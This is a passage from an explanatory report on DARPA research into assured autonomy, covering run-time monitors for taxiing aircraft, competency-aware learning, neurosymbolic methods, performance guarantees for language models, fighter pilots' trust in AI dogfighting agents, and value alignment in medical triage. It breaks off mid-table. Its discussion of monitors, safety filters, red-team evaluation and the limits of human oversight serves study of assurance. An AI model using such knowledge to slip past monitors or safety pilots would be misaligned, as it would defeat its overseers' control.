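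More generally, Cofer questioned whether engineers can always make the monitor and the backup easier to verify than the network they protect. They probably can for taxiing, because a plane that has stopped on an empty runway is usually safe, but a plane in flight can't stop. The team's next problem was avoiding other aircraft in flight, where a safe backup has to predict what the other pilot will do.

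### Demonstrations in the air, on land and underwater

The program's first phase lasted 18 months and ended with demonstrations on three kinds of vehicle. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes them.

| Vehicle and evaluator | Research teams | Demonstration | Result DARPA reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test aircraft (Boeing) | Berkeley, Collins Aerospace, SGT | Taxi past an obstacle; cope with a noisy or blocked camera | It went around the obstacle and stopped when the camera failed |
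| Polaris MRZR military vehicle (Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center) | HRL Laboratories | Follow a planned path around obstacles | "Significant" improvement over a baseline |
| Underwater vehicle (Northrop Grumman) | Vanderbilt, University of Pennsylvania | Inspect a structure on the seafloor without a map | "Significantly" less time and energy; one mission instead of several |

HRL's team used mathematical analysis to find situations in which a network might be unsafe, then confirmed in a simulator that they led to unsafe behavior. The team then moved to a real vehicle, where verified software sorted laser readings into ground and obstacles, and a monitor measured how far the vehicle departed from the mathematical model. This is a useful check because a proof about the model means little once the vehicle stops behaving like it.

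DARPA's account gives no count of runs, failures or needless stops for any of the three. The figures from the taxiing simulations are much more informative than the reports on the real vehicles. The underwater result also measures efficiency more than safety, since a vehicle could finish its inspection sooner by passing too close to the structure.

Neema said at the time that important work remained before anyone could use the technology in the real world. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, a later summary, lists the program's outputs: an architecture and toolbox for assurance, publications, workshops and a competition for software that verifies neural networks. It does not compare these outputs with the 2017 targets, such as cutting the number of physical trials by a factor of 1,000.

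In *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) credit the program with advancing formal methods and run-time monitoring, but add that engineers still lacked a systematic way to find the gaps between such techniques. A verified network and a good monitor might both miss the same danger, and engineers would discover this only by comparing the assumptions behind each.

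### The specification and the assumptions

None of these methods can prove that the specification is right. Boeing's requirement in the Berkeley study was to stay within 1.5 m of the centerline. Asaadi and colleagues used 2 m, which their industrial partner had obtained from professional pilots. An aircraft 1.8 m off the line would fail the first requirement and meet the second. Both limits may be sensible for their purposes, but choosing between them requires judgment about runways and aircraft, which a proof has to take as given.

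A specification also leaves out some hazards. Asaadi and colleagues treated obstacles as a separate safety problem and did not include them in their measure. An aircraft could therefore score 99% confidence on that measure, follow the centerline perfectly, and still hit a fuel truck.

The assumptions raise a similar problem. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) maps how a taxiing aircraft might leave the runway. It shows two possible causes, a malfunctioning steering controller and markings the camera can't see, and notes that there are many others. Engineers can prove that their safeguards cover every cause on such a map, but not that the map is complete. Monitors have the same limit, because they check only for conditions that someone has thought of.

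Run-time monitoring also lets people control the machine in advance, because the engineers who choose the switching distance decide months beforehand when it must stop. This is more reliable than depending on an operator with two seconds to react, and it works even if the operator is asleep. But if the engineers chose the distance badly, the operator may have no way to tell while running the machine.

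DARPA described another weakness in its call for a later program, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022). The agency wrote that monitors and backups kept systems safe, but that switching to the backup too often prevented them from completing their missions. And when engineers found a defect in a network, they could only retrain it, with no guarantee that the defect would go away. The Berkeley team's trouble with the runway crossing is an example.

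### Machines that predict their own success

A monitor usually acts after something has begun to go wrong. In 2019 DARPA announced Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), a program to build systems that assess their own abilities and report them to people before a task. An operator might learn that a drone has a 90% chance of photographing a bridge on a calm day but a 55% chance in strong wind, and send a different drone if the wind is strong.

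The program had four contractors: SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne and BAE Systems. Their contracts totaled about $21 million, according to DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, a summary of the program's plan. Each system would keep a memory of the conditions it had met and summarize its own behavior as simple rules, such as "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly." It would then combine the two into a competency statement, a description of its strategy and expected performance in words people can understand.

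Such a prediction is useful only if it is accurate. DARPA's *CAML*, the web page for the completed program, gives no accuracy results and does not explain how the agency scored them. A common way to score predictions of this kind is the Brier score, which weather forecasters use:

Brier score = average of (predicted chance − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower scores are better. Suppose a drone succeeds on 80% of its missions and predicts 80% every time. Its predictions are right on average and its Brier score is 0.16, but the predictions don't help the operator decide which missions to refuse. A second drone predicts 95% on calm days and 65% on windy days, and both predictions match its actual success rates. If half the days are windy, it also succeeds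 80% of the time overall, and its score is about 0.14. The score improves only slightly, although the operator can now choose to keep the drone at home on windy days. Evaluators should therefore also measure whether operators choose better missions when they see the predictions.

BAE's first software release could detect when a system had entered an environment it had not been trained for, according to Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software*. That warning is useful, but it is far from an accurate probability of success. Predictions are also hardest to trust in unfamiliar surroundings, because the system has little experience there on which to base them.

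### Joining learned and symbolic reasoning

ANSR, a program DARPA proposed in 2022, tried to change the learning itself by combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules and facts. People can read a rule such as "stay 30 m from buildings" and check what follows from it. Neural networks are hard to check, but they process camera images well, which rules alone do not.

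DARPA sketched one way to combine machine learning with known rules. A network first learns from data. Software then looks for a combination of known rules or equations that reproduces what the network has learned, and the result guides the next round of training. The process repeats until the rules stop changing. In use, the network and the rules keep correcting each other until they agree. For example, a network might identify a shape on a river as a truck, but a map and a rule that trucks travel on land would make "boat" a better answer.

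The agency cited two earlier results as grounds for confidence. In one, software learned to control a vehicle through small, readable programs and avoided crashes in an unfamiliar environment. In the other, symbolic reasoning corrected a network's estimates of how objects were positioned and raised accuracy 30 to 40% above the baseline in several cases.

DARPA chose a reconnaissance mission over a crowded city as its main test. A soldier would only mark the area of interest, and the machine would plan its route, identify friends and enemies, and map the dangers. It would also carry a weapon, whose use would be "gated by human on-the-loop". The phrase is confusing because "gated" suggests that a human must approve the weapon's use, while a human on the loop can normally only veto it.

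SpaceWar reported that the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory served as evaluator. Under the call, the evaluator acts as a red team and tries to disprove the performers' safety claims. For example, it changes the types of people and vehicles in a scene, or how they move, and measures how much performance drops. DARPA wanted the drop to be less than 5%. A poor system could meet that target by doing almost equally badly before and after the changes, because the target only limits the drop in performance.

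The agency also wanted a tenfold improvement over existing systems, which it expected to recognize about 60% of objects correctly. Accuracy can't rise tenfold from 60%, so the target makes sense only for other measures, such as the error rate, which would fall from 40% to 4%.

The program's teams also had to map an "assured region", the set of situations in which they could show that the system meets its specification. They would estimate the risk outside that region. This is more useful to a commander than a single verdict of "safe", because she can compare the region with her mission. But in DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023), which announced the teams, program manager Alvaro Velasquez informally described trust as confidence in a system's ability to perform "an underspecified task". A proof can only partly support that kind of trust, because it needs a precise specification.

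ANSR's budget fell from $19 million in fiscal year 2025 to $4 million in fiscal year 2026. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) attributes part of the drop to the program probably nearing its end. DARPA originally scheduled the program to finish around January 2027, and does not appear to have published final results as of early December 2026.

Researchers in the field have been cautious. Vanderbilt University's project page, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, acknowledged that nobody had yet confirmed the expected benefits "in convincing, scaled examples". *NeuroSymbolic Approaches as a Vector for Assured Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report from the US national laboratory PNNL, found that performance and computing requirements limited many existing methods.

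### Predicting how a language model will perform

Generative AI, such as large language models, makes the specification problem worse. People use one model for thousands of tasks, and most of these have nothing like a centerline against which to measure correct behavior. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (June 2024) invited proposals for a program on mathematical guarantees for such models.

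DARPA's *AIQ* web page notes a weakness of ordinary tests, which is that a model that answers a question correctly may fail when someone rewords it. Researchers in the program therefore want to use a model's results on one set of questions to predict how it will do on others.

Lipschitz continuity, one of the mathematical tools that the call mentions, limits how fast an output can change as the input changes. Suppose researchers could prove that a model's chance of answering correctly falls by at most 5 percentage points for each word that someone changes in a question. If the model has a 90% chance on the original question, it must have at least a 75% chance after three changes. But if they could prove only a limit of 40 points per word, they could guarantee nothing after three changes. Finding limits tight enough to be useful is hard for large models.

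The call sets out three levels of difficulty:

- For specific problems, researchers predict a model's results on questions that they have held back. The prediction should come within 5% of the test value.
- For a class of problems, such as logical reasoning, they predict results across the whole class and its combinations with others.
- For what the call terms natural classes, they start with the problems and work out which model design will handle them best.

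A prediction within 5% could be very useful for choosing between models, but it would be little help in anticipating rare disasters. If a model gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 answers, a theory that predicted no dangerous answers would still be well within the 5% target.

DARPA barred any organization from working on both the theories and their evaluation. In December 2025 the software company Kitware announced a $3.7 million contract to do the evaluation (*Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings*, 2025). Its toolkit, MAGNET, tests the theorists' predictions on full-sized models, including on difficult questions unlike those the theorists used. Kitware also developed "evaluation cards", which record what a developer claims about a system and under what conditions. The cards serve as an agreement between developer and evaluator, and make it harder for a developer to weaken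 a claim after seeing the results.

The program was still at an early stage in mid-2026. Its manager, Shafto, wrote in the abstract of a July talk, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, that there was "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". He saw promising directions after the first year. Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026) describes the work but does not report how accurate the predictions were.

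It mentions that researchers had begun using AI to translate the theories into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This should catch errors in the mathematics, but the evaluators will still have to test whether a real model satisfies a theorem's assumptions.

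## How was pilots' trust in an AI that flies fighters measured?

Even when engineers have good evidence that a machine is safe, a pilot may refuse to use it, or may rely on it in situations the evidence doesn't cover. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program (ACE) made pilots' trust its stated goal. Its first manager, Dan Javorsek, wanted an AI to do the split-second flying in a dogfight (a close-range fight between aircraft) while the pilot on board directed a group of uncrewed aircraft. Under DARPA's plan, the pilot might choose the strategy, targets and weapons, and the AI would choose the maneuvers.

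DARPA's *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019) explains that new fighter pilots learn dogfighting because it builds skill and trust, and that the agency hoped it would do the same for AI. DARPA did not expect many real dogfights, but they are convenient to test because they have a clear objective, a measurable outcome and known physical limits. In an interview for Nextgov's *Critical Update*, Javorsek compared flying with an AI to riding a horse rather than a motorcycle, because the rider has to work with another mind.

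Under the plan, checking the AI's flying takes the pilot's attention away from the wider battle, but if she never checks, she can't catch a mistake. A good measure of trust for this job would show both how much she checks and whether she checks at the right moments. The program's published results are mostly about how much pilots checked.

### What the researchers recorded

In the first phase, Soar Technology (SoarTech) led one team's work on trust, working with Collins Aerospace, Raytheon and the University of Iowa, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021). The university flew test pilots in its sensor-equipped L-29 jets. The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights* explains that a safety pilot in the front seat carried out the AI's decisions at the controls, so to the pilot under study, it was as if the AI were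 flying.

This let researchers study trust in the air, with real acceleration and some danger, before any of the program's AIs had flown a fighter. But a pilot who stayed calm may have been trusting the person in the front seat rather than the AI.

The program's researchers used five main kinds of evidence. All of them have other possible explanations.

| Measure | Possible sign of trust | What else could produce it |
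|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | High ratings | A smooth flight, faith in the safety pilot, or a wish to please the testers |
| Eye and head direction | Few glances at what the AI is doing | An absorbing second task, overload, or boredom |
| Heart rate and other bodily signals | Calm | Low workload, boredom, or long experience of hard turns |
| Taking back control | Few takeovers | Failure to notice errors, an easy flight, or fear of making things worse |
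| Performance on a second task | A high score | Skill, an easy task, or neglect of the AI |

As in the explainable AI studies, questionnaires are limited because a pilot can sincerely report trust that the system doesn't deserve. Takeovers seem more objective, but they depend on the situation as well as on trust. *Automating Flight Control* reports that DARPA considered a measure from self-driving cars, miles per disengagement, which is how far a car travels before a person takes over. That distance depends partly on the road. Similarly, a pilot will take over less often if the AI's opponent is easy to beat.

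Workload is probably the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, a University of Iowa thesis, looked for phases of air combat that raise or lower a pilot's workload while an AI flies. If a pilot's heart rate jumps when the enemy closes in, she may be working harder to follow the fight, or be afraid of the enemy, without trusting the AI any less. Richardson, Buchner and colleagues, in *Psychophysiological Models of Cognitive States Can Be Operator-Agnostic*, use bodily signals to predict trust, workload and awareness of the situation. A change in one of these signals isn't enough to tell which of the three has changed.

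It is also hard to get clean data in a jet during a tight turn. *Measuring Pilot Physiology During In-Flight Training and Implications for Real-Time Monitoring* notes that few studies had checked whether researchers can record physiological signals in real flight, and fewer still during extreme maneuvers. The paper's own study had three participants.

Researchers can narrow down the explanations by combining measures. If a pilot looks up and takes over more often and gives lower ratings while her workload stays the same, falling trust is a likely cause. *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes an in-flight trial of a combination like this. Across nine scenarios, nine pilots managed a mission while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled their own aircraft in a dogfight.

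Highland and colleagues identified three potential indicators of trust that a computer could track during the flight: disengagements, the pilot's pattern of checking on the autonomy, and mental workload. They used traditional questionnaires to validate these indicators. Agreement with a questionnaire is some evidence that the indicators track what pilots feel, but nine pilots are too few to show how well the indicators would work for others. The researchers left for future work the question of whether the pilots' trust was appropriate, too high or too low.

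### The amount of trust and its calibration

How much a pilot trusts the AI is a poor measure of whether her trust is calibrated. In this made-up example, an AI flies 100 short engagements, and instructors later judge that it flew 90 well and 10 badly. Four pilots each watch all 100 and can take over at any time.

| Pilot | Relied on the AI when it was right | Relied on the AI when it was wrong | Takeovers | Correct decisions |
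|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 10 | 82 |
| B | 88 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 10 | 96 |
| C | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 90 |
| D | 60 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 40 | 70 |

Pilots A and B take over equally often, so counting disengagements would give them the same trust score. But A takes over a tenth of the time regardless of what the AI does, while B catches eight of the AI's ten errors. C trusts the AI completely and catches no errors, but still makes more correct decisions than A or D. D catches every error but interrupts so often that she would have little time to run a battle. DARPA might still prefer D to C if one bad engagement could end in a collision.

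Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a SoarTech briefing, gives a more formal definition, which he takes from the researchers Okamura and Yamada. It compares three probabilities:

- P(auto), the chance that the AI succeeds at a task;
- P(man), the chance that the pilot would succeed by flying herself;
- P(trust), the pilot's own estimate of P(auto).

A pilot overtrusts the AI if she thinks it would win more often than she would, but it would actually win less often (P(trust) > P(man) > P(auto)). She undertrusts it if she thinks it would win less often than she would, but it would actually win more often (P(trust) < P(man) < P(auto)). For example, a pilot who would win 60% of fights overtrusts the AI if she thinks it would win 70% and it would win only 40%. If she thinks it would win 95% and it would win 80%, she doesn't count as overtrusting it, because letting it fly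 is still the better choice. This definition makes sense for deciding who should fly, but it could miss a pilot who checks on the AI too rarely because she believes it almost never loses.

To apply the definition, researchers need to know how good the AI is in a given situation, not just on average. SoarTech planned to have separate software estimate this from the AI's past performance in similar situations. The company showed pilots the estimate in a virtual-reality cockpit, as a chance of winning within the next 30 seconds. The display also showed the AI's assessment of whether it was on the offensive or the defensive, and was meant to warn of hard turns.

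Pilots found the offensive-defensive indicator useful, though some wanted to see it only when the AI was on the defensive. The turn warning was not fully working when pilots evaluated the display. The chance of winning was hard to calculate, and Taylor noted that the estimate had to be reliable to be useful. He also pointed out that a display meant to calibrate trust must sometimes lower the pilot's trust in the system. ACE aimed both to increase trust and to calibrate it, and those aims conflict when the AI is weak.

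### From a simulator to an F-16

ACE's first public success came in a contest that tested the AIs' skill, not pilots' trust in them. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest, which the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory ran for DARPA. Eight teams built AIs to fly simulated F-16s. The AIs fought opponents programmed by the laboratory in November 2019 and January 2020, then fought each other in an online scrimmage in May 2020. At the finals that August, the champion, Heron Systems' AI, beat an F-16 pilot 5–0.

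The human pilot wore a virtual-reality headset whose display was intended to give the same information the AI received, and both sides had only guns. This made the comparison fairly even, but the AI did not have to find its opponent with imperfect sensors. The pilot fought the AI rather than supervising it, so the result could not show whether pilots would let it fly them. Javorsek's *Air Combat Simulation and Training* (2021) presents the AI's win as proof that AI can outperform people in some aspects of air combat, but calls it "debatable" where the human should sit on the loop.

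In February 2021, pairs of AI-controlled F-16s fought a single enemy in simulation, this time with a missile as well. Javorsek said the new engagements let researchers assess whether the AIs followed restrictions meant to stop them from shooting friendly aircraft, which he considered an important step in building trust. Whether an AI follows such restrictions is a more direct test of whether it deserves trust than its win rate.

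DARPA had planned to fly small uncrewed aircraft next but went straight to the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. Four organizations flew their AIs on it in December 2022, against simulated opponents and with a safety pilot on board. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulations.

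Work on trust continued alongside these flights. In late January 2023, the Air Force Test Pilot School held a "Trust Capstone" in simulators to gauge how well pilots and AIs were aligned. DARPA planned to follow it with flights in the X-62A that year to calibrate trust. Results from either would have addressed the program's stated goal most directly, but DARPA does not appear to have published any, including how many pilots took part, how much they trusted the AI, or how often that trust was justified.

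In September 2023, the X-62A fought a crewed F-16 over Edwards Air Force Base in California, in what DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls the first such tests in the air. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the two aircraft started with defensive maneuvers and built up to nose-to-nose attacks, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of 21 test flights.

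Officials would not say how many of the dogfights the AI won, citing national security, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Ryan Hefron, who had taken over from Javorsek, added that asking who won did not necessarily capture the nuance of the testing. His point is reasonable for flights meant mainly to show that an AI could fly safely, but the win record would help to estimate P(auto). Without such evidence, outsiders could not judge whether the pilots' trust was justified, even if DARPA published every trust score.

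Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A for an hour in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reports that he had seen enough to trust the AI with deciding whether to launch weapons. The AI's maneuvers on one flight are weak evidence that it can be trusted with that decision, and ACE's plan allowed for a human to choose the targets and weapons. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that the X-62A tests did not include real-world sensors or uncooperative enemies.

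### How flight rules became automatic checks

Pilots who practice dogfighting follow safety rules, such as limits on how close they may come to another aircraft. For an AI, engineers have to translate these rules into quantities that software can check. According to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, the AI followed all the training rules in the September dogfights.

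*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis that predates the dogfights, covers a planned flight test in which two aircraft fly in formation. It sets requirements for both the software and the test. Engineers must simulate every scenario before the flight, and the limits on the aircraft's flight must leave a safety pilot enough room to recover the aircraft if it crosses one.

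One way to enforce a distance rule is a control barrier function, a formula that limits how fast an aircraft may approach a boundary. As a simple illustration, suppose two jets must stay at least 1,000 feet apart. Let h be the distance between them minus 1,000 feet. The software could require that

rate of change of h ≥ −0.5 × h per second

At 3,000 feet, h is 2,000, so the jets may close at up to 1,000 feet per second. At 1,400 feet they may close at only 200 feet per second, and at 1,000 feet not at all. A filter between the AI and the controls adjusts the AI's commands only when they break the rule.

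A real jet can't change course instantly, so the filter also has to predict the aircraft's path. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes filters that calculate where the aircraft would go if a backup controller took over, and check that it would reach a safe state without breaking a limit. It tests collision and boundary protection around a neural network in a simulation of the X-62A.

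*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flights of a filter called Guardrails on the real aircraft in September 2024. The filter smoothly blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller, whereas the Simplex arrangement switches between controllers. Guardrails passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. Such attempts are a demanding test, but a human flew the aircraft, and an AI might push against the limits in ways a human pilot would not think of.

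### When the safety pilot never takes over

The safety pilots on the X-62A could disengage the AI independently, and Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. This is good evidence that they saw no failure they judged serious enough to stop, but much weaker evidence that the AI is reliable. Even if all 21 flights had included a dogfight, the lack of takeovers would establish with 95% confidence only that pilots need to take over on fewer than about 13% of flights. That calculation also assumes that the AI stayed the same, but engineers updated the software between flights, sometimes overnight.

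The safety pilots may also have had too little time to prevent some accidents. If the two jets approached each other at 1,200 miles per hour, they would have closed the last 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. A pilot would have had to spot a problem well before then or rely on automatic protection. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credits the aircraft's "safety trip system" with letting engineers fly updated AIs again within hours. Kohler does not report how often automatic systems stepped in, which one would also need to know to interpret the pilots' record.

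A safety pilot's main job is to watch the AI. The pilot ACE envisioned would be busy commanding other aircraft and might miss an error that a safety pilot would catch. Researchers could test for this by introducing failures in a simulator while the pilot performs the command task. They would also need to include flights without failures to measure how often the pilot takes over unnecessarily.

### Trust research since the dogfights

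Some newer research tries to direct the pilot's attention as well as measure it. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), which DARPA partly funded through ACE, pilots did combat-related tasks during live maneuvers while simulated autonomous agents appeared to control the aircraft. The pilots performed better, had a lower workload and trusted the autonomy more when they used a system for calibrating their attention. The first two results are encouraging, but whether the added trust is good depends on whether pilots still caught the autonomy's errors.

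PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes a simulation by other researchers in which fighter pilots monitored four drones at once for errors and picked one to strike a ground target. An unreliable drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust. That would be sensible if they still trusted only the drones that worked, but dangerous if their trust extended to the faulty one.

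In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) directly varied the quality of the machine's advice. The study was an internal project of their employer, CAE USA, and was not part of ACE. Its 28 participants, half of them military pilots, sat in an F-16 simulator and used a tablet to command four drones against enemy air defenses. In each of four missions, the system gave confidence scores for five possible targets, some of which were decoys, and the experimenters controlled whether the scores were right. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout the mission, and a reminder blinked if they went 45 seconds without giving a rating.

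Average trust was 3.82 in the two missions where the advice was good or started out good, and 2.37 in the two where it was bad or started out bad. People's trust therefore responded to the quality of the advice, but the system also showed them after each decision whether they had been right, and a pilot in combat might not find out so quickly.

In mixed missions where the first three recommendations were good and the last two bad, average trust was not significantly lower than when all five were good. Scielzo and Lin conclude that accuracy early in a mission anchored people's trust, and that later changes in accuracy did not significantly alter it. The result is not conclusive, because an average over a whole mission could hide a late drop in trust. If it holds up, a pilot whose AI starts well and then begins to fail might be slow to notice. A test that kept the AI's reliability constant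 would not reveal this problem.

The bodily signals were much less informative than the ratings. Only some of the pilots' heart data was usable, because the simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless wristbands and experimenters made mistakes in collecting the data. Heart rates in the minute around each piece of feedback differed significantly from those in the rest of the mission, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The comparison also combined feedback that should have raised trust with feedback that should have lowered it. At most, the result suggests that pilots' heart rates changed in response to feedback, which doesn't establish that a computer could use heart rate to tell whether a pilot trusted the AI.

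## Do people hand decisions to a machine that shares their values?

A dogfight has a winner, so researchers could in principle check whether a pilot was right to trust an AI. DARPA designed In the Moment, its triage program, for military decisions that can't be checked this way. Suppose a medic reaches two people after a bombing. One set off the bomb and is bleeding heavily from the abdomen. The other is a victim with a less serious arm wound. Experienced medics might disagree about whom to treat first even if they agree on every medical fact.

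DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) calls a decision difficult when trusted experts would choose differently and no choice is objectively right. The experts must also choose quickly, with uncertain information and conflicting values. Engineers can test a self-driving car against the rules of the road, but these decisions have no agreed right answers to test against. Matt Turek, then the program's manager, borrowed an idea from medical imaging, where radiologists often disagree about the exact edge of an organ. Researchers there compare an algorithm's outline with the outlines that many experts draw, and they call the algorithm comparable to a human if its outline falls within the experts' range.

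In the Moment also tries to match algorithms to individuals. DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) gives the program's hypothesis that people will be more willing to trust AI with difficult decisions if the algorithm is aligned to them individually, with trust "instantiated through delegation". AI researchers often base trust on technical performance, such as a low error rate, but Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, based it on human qualities such as risk tolerance, rule-following and values.

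The program tests the hypothesis in five steps:

1. Researchers choose the attributes that seem to drive difficult decisions.
2. They measure those attributes in a person by asking what the person would do in a series of scenarios.
3. Engineers steer an algorithm toward a target profile of attributes.
4. Researchers calculate the alignment score between the algorithm's decisions and the person's profile.
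5. They show the person the algorithm's decisions, without saying who or what made them, and ask whether the person would delegate to that decision-maker.

### Choosing and measuring attributes

A key decision-making attribute is a tendency that shapes a person's choices when there is no right answer. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, drew six from psychological research and interviews with triage experts. They were sticking to protocol, treating people equally, avoiding risk, staying with current patients, favoring patients who behaved well, and saving the most people. The program's main study of military medical staff used a different list:

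| Attribute | What the person gives weight to | Example of a choice that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Merit focus | A patient's moral responsibility for what happened | Treat the bomber or the victim first |
| Affiliation focus | A patient's ties to the medic's own unit | Treat a comrade or a stranger first |
| Personal safety | The medic's own safety | Cross open ground to a patient, or wait |
| Search or stay | Finding more patients | Leave a patient to look for others, or keep treating |

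The scenario questions, called probes, each force a trade-off on one attribute. A good profile takes many probes, which is a practical problem. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, estimated that they needed 30 to 50 per person for each scenario. Their team, at SoarTech and the University of Massachusetts Lowell, asked fewer and used statistics to estimate the rest of each person's pattern.

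In the team's first study, ten people gave a total of 28 answers, which fell into visible clusters. The team regards the attributes as stable traits, but clusters among ten people can't show that a medic who favors victims today will still favor them next month. DARPA treated the question as open. About two years into the work, it wrote that "we need to understand what to align to", and in a call to small companies, it asked them to validate the hypothesis that the attributes are "identifiable and measurable".

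### Steering a machine toward a profile

Kitware, one of two companies that built the algorithms, started by giving language models written instructions, such as to place a high value on fairness. Hu and colleagues used 62 triage scenarios in which each answer was labeled high or low on an attribute. Because a model's answers vary, the software ran each question ten times, five with the target instruction and five with the opposite one. It added a vote to an answer each time the model gave it under the target instruction and subtracted one each time the model gave it under the opposite.

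With this method, the best model's score rose from 43.8 to 84.3 out of 100. The score combines accuracy on high and low targets, so a model can't do well by always choosing the fairest option. Another model, Falcon, stayed at about 42. The scenarios were easy in one respect, because their writers made the labels obvious to human readers.

Steering changes which patient the machine treats. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), which describes a Kitware demonstration, a model steered toward rewarding good behavior first treats a person who tried to stop a thief, then the thief.

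Kitware later had the language model rate the options instead of choosing among them. In *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage* (Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, 2025), the model rates from 0 to 100 how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and ordinary arithmetic then picks the option closest to the target. This raised the average alignment score on triage scenarios by 31% over an unsteered model. Some improvement was likely, because the arithmetic selects options by almost the same quantity that the score measures.

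Matching several attributes at once is harder. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the method outside medicine, including on pairs of chatbot answers with up to five attributes. A small model picked the answer that better matched the attributes 59% of the time and a much larger one 68%, compared with 50% by chance.

Parallax Advanced Research, the other company, used case-based reasoning, in which software finds a similar past decision and adapts it. As Molineaux, Weber and colleagues describe in *Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage*, the software looks for cases that match both the patient's condition and the target profile, so a machine steered toward a medic who sticks to plans draws on decisions by people who did the same. Cohn and colleagues report that the developers validated each version but give no accuracy figures, so readers can't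 tell from their account which company steered its software better. Raytheon BBN and SoarTech, the program's teams for measuring people, supplied the datasets and the functions for detecting profiles. Sharing these measures makes the teams' results easier to compare, but if the measures miss something medics care about, every team's results will miss it too.

### The alignment score

Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues publish a formula for the score on one attribute. With values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it is

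alignment score = 1 − |average value of the machine's choices − target value|

The printed formula omits the absolute value bars around the difference, so a machine that fell short of the target would score above 1, the value defined as perfect.

Suppose a medic has a merit focus of 0.8 and an affiliation focus of 0.3, and the machine's choices average 0.6 and 0.4. Then

merit focus: 1 − |0.6 − 0.8| = 0.8

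affiliation focus: 1 − |0.4 − 0.3| = 0.9

The formula does not combine attributes. As an illustration, the plain average of the two scores is 0.85.

The medic and the machine can have the same average even if they disagree on every decision. In ten dilemmas like the bombing, the medic might treat the victim first in the first five and the attacker first in the last five, while the machine does the reverse. Both would have an average merit focus of 0.5, so the machine would get a perfect score of 1 despite never making the same choice as the medic.

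SoarTech found another problem with single numbers. When the team represented a person's attribute by one value, alignment scores bunched between 0.3 and 0.5, even for AI decisions that the researchers had designed to be ideally aligned. The team switched to comparing whole patterns of choices with a measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence:

divergence = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

Here p is the share of the medic's choices that are of each kind, q is the same for the machine, and m is the average of p and q. The divergence is 0 if the two patterns of choices are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. If the medic chooses the patient more likely to survive 80% of the time and the machine does so 50% of the time, the divergence is about 0.07. If the machine does so only 20% of the time, it is about 0.28.

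Unlike an average, this measure can distinguish a medic who always takes a middle course from one who swings between extremes. But if researchers pool answers from different cases, it would still give the machine in the ten dilemmas a perfect result. Researchers could reveal the problem by reporting a patient-by-patient count of agreement next to the score.

### The study of military medical staff

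*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports the program's main published test. McVay led the evaluation team at CACI, but some of the researchers came from Kitware and Raytheon BBN, whose work the study tested. The researchers recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and analyzed results from 64.

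Each participant first answered questions that measured the attributes. The researchers then picked the available target profiles closest to and furthest from the participant's own. Participants saw decisions from an AI steered toward each profile and from an unsteered baseline AI, and rated their trust in each decision-maker. They also had to choose which one they would delegate to.

| Outcome | Relationship with alignment | Observations |
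|---|---|---|
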